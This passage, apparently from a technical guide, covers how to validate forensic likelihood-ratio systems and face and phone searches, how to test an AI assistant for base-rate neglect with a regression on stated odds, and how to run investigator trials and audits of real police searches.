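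The review found no clear answer to what counts as a good Cllr. Only 80 of the publications reported the measure, and none of the publications on DNA did. Values depended heavily on the test material. In one study of face comparison, Cllr on seven years of European proficiency tests ranged from 0.12 to 1.66, and three of the seven values were above 1. Van Lierop and colleagues want laboratories to test their systems on shared public datasets, because a system with a Cllr of 0.3 on easy photographs may be worse than one with 0.6 on hard photographs.

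#### What to hold back from training

The test should include whatever will be new to the system in a real case. McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic activity classification using digital traces from iPhones*, built a system that uses a phone's stored movement data to assess what its owner was doing. Volunteers carried four iPhones each during 19 activities, such as running, punching and riding a tram. The researchers tested the system only on people whose data they had not used to train it. Of the 171 pairs of activities, 167 had a Cllr below 1. Trains and trams were the hardest to tell apart, with a Cllr of 1.02, nearly all of which was discrimination loss.

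When the researchers also left one iPhone model out of the training data and tested the system on that model, Cllr rose by 0.04 on average. For distinguishing a car journey from a ride up in a lift, Cllr rose from 0.50 to 0.69. A police laboratory could run the same kind of test by leaving a camera model or a type of footage out of the training data and testing its system on that.

The share of correct answers can't replace Cllr. One method McCarthy and colleagues tried picked the right activity 86.6% of the time and had an average Cllr of 0.61. The method they chose was right 85.0% of the time but had a Cllr of 0.50, because its LRs were closer to what the evidence supported.

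#### Errors that a good Cllr can hide

Cllr gives equal weight to same-source and different-source pairs, which amounts to assuming even prior odds, a poor assumption for a suspect found by a search. A system could give an LR of a million to every same-source pair and to one different-source pair in 1,000, and an LR close to 0 to the rest. Its Cllr would be 0.01, which looks almost perfect. But its LR of a million should be 1,000, because that result is only 1,000 times as common among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. For someone from a pool of a million people, the report would give a 50% chance of being the source, when the correct figure is 0.1%.

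Empirical cross-entropy, or ECE, corrects this by including the prior. If P is the prior probability and O the prior odds,

ECE = P × [average of log₂(1 + 1/(LR × O)) over same-source pairs] + (1 − P) × [average of log₂(1 + LR × O) over different-source pairs]

At even prior odds, ECE equals Cllr. At a prior of one in a million, the imaginary system's ECE is about 47 times that of a system that always gives an LR of 1. Laboratories usually plot ECE against the prior odds, and those that support suspect searches should extend the plot to priors as low as one in a million.

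An overall figure can also hide differences between groups, as Geradts found for faces of different ancestry, so the laboratory should draw a separate Tippett plot for each group.

Nobody knows the true LR for a real pair, only whether the two items share a source. Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, got around this by inventing a population whose measurements followed known distributions, so that he could calculate the true LRs. When the trace exactly matched the suspect's average measurement, the true LR was about 2.2 for a suspect who was average for the population and 3.3 for a less typical one. Methods that scored only similarity missed this difference and did badly. Methods that also accounted for how typical the measurements were came reasonably close to the true values.

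Lund and Iyer add that the choice of test pairs is as subjective as the choices behind an LR. A laboratory can make the choice easier to challenge by publishing the pairs, or at least describing them, before it runs the test.

### How many comparisons an LR of 10,000 needs

If an LR of 10,000 is correct, that value occurs 10,000 times less often among different-source pairs than among same-source pairs, so a tester has to look for a very rare event. The number of comparisons needed depends on what the tester wants to show.

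| Aim | Different-source comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Justify an LR of 10,000 to a reader who has only the test results | About 10,000, with no false matches |
| Be 95% confident that the false match rate is below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000, with no false matches |
| Measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within a factor of about two | About 100,000, with about ten false matches |
| Do the same when only 5% of same-source pairs get an LR near 10,000 | About 2 million |

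The first three rows assume that nearly all same-source pairs match. The figure in the first row comes from Laplace's rule of succession. After k false matches in n comparisons, the rule puts the probability of a false match in the next comparison at (k + 1)/(n + 2), if the reader has no other information. After 100 comparisons without an error, that probability is 1 in 102, so the LR can't exceed 102 however good the match looks.

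*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) does a similar calculation for examiners who report an "identification". A reader who expects only that examiners' conclusions tend to favor the correct answer gives an identification an LR of 4. In the test data, examiners reported an identification for 61.4% of same-source pairs and 0.147% of different-source pairs, a ratio of about 418. The reader's LR approaches 418 only as the number of test comparisons grows.

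Comparisons that share people provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons. Two thousand people form about two million pairs, but each person appears in 1,999 of them, so a few people with very ordinary faces could cause most of the false matches. The laboratory should therefore report the number of people as well as the number of pairs.

Researchers have run tests of this kind on DNA software, which reports LRs for whether someone contributed to a mixed sample. *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* (2023) used 338 comparisons with true contributors and 31,912 with other people. It grouped the results by LR and checked how often the person compared was a contributor in each group. Only part of the LR range had enough comparisons of both kinds to judge calibration. In a calibrated program, at most about three of the 31,912 comparisons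 with other people would give an LR of 10,000 or more, too few to measure anything precisely.

In *Are reported likelihood ratios well calibrated?* (2019), Hannig, Riman and colleagues tested two unnamed DNA programs on mixtures from two or three people. One increasingly overstated the evidence against the suspect as its likelihood ratios (LRs) rose above 1. The other seemed to overstate it by a little less than a factor of ten. There was too little data to show whether either program was calibrated for large LRs. Hannig and Iyer developed the method into a formal test in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science* (2022).

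A simple version of the method needs no special software. If the system is calibrated, the share of same-source pairs with LRs between 100 and 1,000, divided by the share of different-source pairs with LRs in that range, must also be between 100 and 1,000. If 8% of same-source pairs and 0.4% of different-source pairs fall in the range, the ratio is 20, so the system overstates these LRs at least fivefold on average.

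### The whole search

A pair test shows how strong the evidence from a score is, but not how many innocent people a search returns. To measure that, the tester has to run complete searches with known answers, including target-absent searches, where the person sought is not in the data. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) runs each face search twice, once with other photographs of the person in the gallery and once without them. Because the probe image is the same both times, the results show what changes when the right answer is missing.

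Suppose c is the coverage, and s is the share of searches that return the right person when the gallery includes them. Let m₁ be the average number of innocent people returned when the right person is in the gallery, and m₀ the average when they are not. Then

innocent people returned per offender found = [c × m₁ + (1 − c) × m₀] / (c × s)

A search might return three innocent people on average, whether or not the offender is in the gallery, and find 90% of the offenders who are in it. A test in which the offender is always in the gallery would then give 3.3 innocent people per offender found. If the offender is in the gallery in only 10% of searches, the figure is 33. The reports fail the test if they predict far fewer innocent people than the searches return.

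The tester should count the innocent people returned as well as the searches that return them. The National Physical Laboratory measured how often a target-absent search returned anyone above the threshold. On that measure, a search that returns one innocent person counts the same as one that returns 200, the longest list the laboratory assumed, although the longer list puts many more people at risk.

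Target-absent tests would still be needed even if a database held everyone's face, because a poor image can keep the right person off the list. *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* suggests that target-absent searches will disappear, because Clearview AI expected to have nearly everyone's face in its database, and cites the company's claim to hold 30 billion images. But those images could show the same people many times over, and many police forces search only booking photographs.

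#### Images and areas like those in casework

The National Physical Laboratory recruited its volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and the photographers retook out-of-focus photographs. A test for shop robberies would need volunteers in hats walking past real shop cameras at night. Closed cases could also supply footage, if evidence other than the face search established who was in it.

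For phone searches, volunteers could carry different phones through areas like those in real warrants, such as a bank on a busy road, and along the streets just outside. The company that holds the data would run the search and release only the volunteers' results and a count of the other devices. The volunteers' results would show how often the search misses a phone that was inside the area and how often it returns one that was outside. Repeating the search at the same hour on ordinary days would show how many innocent people's phones to expect.

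The test should include the people who review the results, unlike the National Physical Laboratory's test. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* reports that reviewers made errors on more than half of the candidate lists for adult faces, and that passport officers did no better than students. In *Face search in CCTV surveillance*, people used one photograph to look for a person in security footage. When the person wasn't there, they were right only 57% of the time, though they did better with several photographs. A force that relies on reviewers to remove false matches needs to measure how many they remove and how many correct matches they discard.

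Even a realistic test can't measure coverage (how often the right person is in the gallery), because the tester sets that rate. Police have to estimate it from real cases.

### The assistant

An assistant's stated probabilities can be wrong even if the LRs and the search are sound. To test for base-rate neglect, the tester writes one case file and changes only the size of the pool and the LR. Five pool sizes and five LRs make 25 versions, and running each version 20 times in fresh sessions gives 500 answers. The tester then fits

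log(stated posterior odds) = c + a × log(prior odds) + b × log(LR)

If the assistant follows Bayes' rule, both slopes, a and b, are 1 and the constant c is 0. If a is below 1, the assistant gives the prior too little weight, which is base-rate neglect. If b is below 1, it gives the evidence too little weight.

The test has to use priors as low as those in real searches. The table compares the plumber, who has a prior of one in a million and an LR of 10,000, to an ordinary suspect, who has a prior of 10% and an LR of 9. The slope on the LR is 1 in both cases.

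| Slope on the prior | Stated chance for the plumber | Stated chance for the ordinary suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 75% |
| 0 (prior ignored) | 99.99% | 90% |

A slope of 0.8 barely changes the ordinary suspect's chance, but it makes the plumber's 14 times too high. A tester who used only priors between 10% and 50% could easily dismiss the error as noise.

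The assistant should give its answers as odds or as "one in N", because a rounded answer of 0% or 100% has no usable logarithm. If it still answers 0% or 100%, the tester should report how many times it did so, since leaving those answers out would hide the worst mistakes.

#### Where the regression comes from

Economists have used this regression to study people. In *Bayes rule as a descriptive model* (1980), Grether tested psychologists' claim that people ignore prior information. The results supported the claim for people who were inexperienced or had no money at stake, but were less clear for the others. In a 2019 review of such experiments, Daniel Benjamin found that people typically give too little weight to both the prior and the evidence.

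Researchers now apply similar methods to language models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures the correlation between how far a model's log odds move and how far they should move. A slope is a better test of calibration than a correlation, because a model whose log odds always moved half as far as they should would have a perfect correlation but a slope of 0.5.

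*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses two slopes to separate how much of an earlier belief a model keeps from how strongly it responds to new evidence. It also explains that a low slope on the earlier belief is not always a mistake, because a good Bayesian will stop trusting a rate from a possibly unreliable source once the evidence clearly contradicts it. The test file should therefore specify that the pool is certain. Otherwise, an assistant that reasonably doubts the detective's estimate would seem to neglect the base rate.

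In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict after hearing evidence under prosecution and defence conditions. All of them departed from Bayes' rule, even when instructed to follow it. A tester should therefore run each file twice, with the same request coming once from a prosecutor and once from a defence lawyer.

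The same paper found that large models can imitate Grether's model when given its equation. A tester can therefore check the test itself by telling a model to give the prior half its proper weight, then seeing whether the regression returns a slope of about 0.5.

#### Changing one fact at a time

The regression covers only files that state the pool and the LR. Other versions of the file should test the mistakes that an assistant could make in a real investigation:

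| Change to the file | Correct response | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pool | Ask for it, or show several pools | A single probability |
| Reveal that a search found the person, with the pool stated | Almost no change: from 50% to 53% in the earlier DNA example | Dividing the LR by the size of the database |
| Reveal that a search found the person, with no pool or other evidence stated | A much lower prior than for an ordinary suspect | The same probability as before |
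| Add a line-up built around the face match | A small rise, such as from 5% to 6% | A rise to 34%, as for an independent witness |
| Add "I'm sure it's him" from the detective | No change | Any consistent rise |
| Add a timecard that shows him at work | A large fall | Little or no change |

The timecard matters because an assistant that never changed its answer would pass a test that used only the detective's opinion. The tester should also add a real fact from the detective, such as a tattoo, to see whether the assistant takes it into account.

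An assistant that leaves the calculation to code should get slopes of exactly 1 if the inputs are correct. Most of its errors will come earlier, when the model chooses a pool or fails to notice that two pieces of evidence share an origin. The tester should compare the inputs with an answer key, then check that the final paragraph still contains the right numbers.

#### What the slopes can't detect

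*Two base rates, two weights* (2026) identifies an error that this regression can miss. A judgement should account for how common the evidence is, as well as how common the outcome is. Suppose a suspect has a 10% prior chance of guilt, and a certain kind of evidence turns up for 80% of guilty people and 20% of innocent ones, so that it turns up for 26% of people overall. The correct chance of guilt given that evidence is 8% divided by 26%, or 31%, and the chance of innocence is 69%.

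An assistant that gave the 26% only half its proper weight would divide by the square root of 26%, which is 51%. It would then put guilt at 16% and innocence at 35%. These are still in the correct ratio of 8 to 18, so a tester who calculated the odds from both answers would find nothing wrong with the slopes. The error shows up only in the sum of the two probabilities, which is 51% instead of 100%. The tester should therefore ask for the chance that the person is the offender in one session and the chance that the person isn't in another, and check that they add up to 100%.

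Invented files are also tidier than real ones. A good result on a two-page file doesn't show that the assistant will find the travel card among 4,000 pages of phone records. Testers can make the task harder by planting the changed facts in closed case files with the names removed.

### A trial with investigators

Most of the reader experiments described earlier used students or members of the public. An experiment on police reports should use detectives, prosecutors and the judges who sign warrants, and randomly assign them different versions of the same report.

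Italian police use a face search system that always returns 50 candidates from a database of more than 10 million images. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) had 180 untrained people study a face for five seconds and then look for it in lists of 50. The face was missing from half of the lists. Some people saw similarity percentages, some saw them but were told to ignore them, and some did not see them. When the face was missing, people made fewer false identifications if they saw eight candidates at a time than if they saw four or one.

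A trial of reports could proceed as follows:

1. Give each investigator a case file with one of four reports: no face match, "93% match, strong lead", an LR alone, or the model report with three pools.
2. Ask for the probability that the person is the offender before and after reading the report.
3. Ask what the investigator would do next, with choices that include checking work records, holding a line-up and requesting an arrest warrant.
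4. Have the investigator write the paragraph about the match for a warrant application.
5. Give that paragraph to a judge who has not seen the report, and ask for a probability and a decision.

The last two steps test whether officers keep the pool size when they retype the result. Within each version, some investigators should read about a pool of 300,000 and others about one of 3 million. If both groups give the same probability, they are ignoring the base rate.

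The match should be wrong in most of the trial's case files, as it probably is in real searches. If it were right in half of them, an investigator who treated every match as an even chance would look well calibrated. The trial should mainly measure how many investigators would arrest an innocent person without independent evidence. It should also count how many drop a correct lead without checking it, because a report that led investigators to dismiss every match would do well on the first measure.

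Suppose 40% of investigators who read "93% match, strong lead" would request an arrest warrant. The researchers would need about 150 investigators for each version, or 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. Naser and colleagues had 20 people in each of nine groups. Giving each investigator several files would help, but answers from the same person would be related, so the total number of answers would overstate how much information they provide.

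Investigators in an experiment know that nobody will go to jail, and no victim's family is waiting for news. A better report that works in the experiment might therefore fail in real investigations.

### An audit of real searches

To find out what happens in practice, a police force has to log every search before anyone sees the result. The log should record the image or area searched, the data covered, the pool, the candidates and any stated LR or probability. Officers would later add whether they followed up each candidate, what independent evidence they found, and who the offender turned out to be. Detroit's agreed audit starts from cases where face recognition helped to obtain an arrest warrant, so it will leave out leads that did not contribute to one.

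A charge or conviction doesn't prove that the match was right. Police may charge someone because of the match, so the charge can repeat the mistake that the audit is supposed to detect. Suppose a force has 1,000 leads, of which 50 are right, and charges everyone whom a witness then picks from a line-up. With the rates used earlier, witnesses pick half of the 50 offenders and 40% of the 950 innocent people, so the force charges 405 people, of whom 25 (6%) are guilty. An audit that counted charges as successes would put the share of correct leads at 41%, when it is actually 5%.

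Convictions are better evidence than charges that a match was correct, but innocent people sometimes plead guilty, and a jury may have relied on the match. Some correct matches also don't lead to convictions. Prosecutors may drop a case against the right person because a witness won't testify. A man the software correctly identified on the footage may be acquitted of theft because being there was not a crime.

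The audit therefore needs its own judgement of each lead. A reviewer who hasn't seen the score or the charging decision should decide whether the matched person was the one sought, using evidence that doesn't depend on the match, such as fingerprints, recovered property or video showing that person somewhere else at the time. The reviewer should be able to answer "right", "wrong" or "unresolved".

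Police can't settle every lead, and they tend to work hardest on the ones they already believe. To correct for this, the auditors could draw a random sample that includes leads the police dropped and try to resolve each one. They should start with records the police already hold, because an audit is a poor reason to intrude on people who are probably innocent. If some leads stay unresolved, the auditors can report a range by counting those leads first as all wrong and then as all right. For example, if 15 of 400 leads proved right, 325 proved wrong and 60 stayed unresolved, the share of correct leads is between 4% and 19%.

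The auditors can then group the leads by the probability stated in each report. If 400 reports each gave a 5% chance, about 20 of the leads should be correct, although chance variation could plausibly produce anything from about 12 to 29. With only 40 such reports, the expected number would be two, and the auditors could not reliably tell a true rate of 5% from one of 10%. Small forces would have to combine their logs, which they could do only if they recorded the same information.

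An audit like this would also supply numbers that have to be assumed in the other tests. For example, auditors could estimate coverage from the share of searches in which the offender later proved to be in the data. That estimate is likely to be too high, because it would come only from solved cases and offenders already on file are probably easier to catch. The log would miss searches that officers ran through another agency or a private service without recording them, so auditors should compare it with the access records of every system the force can use.
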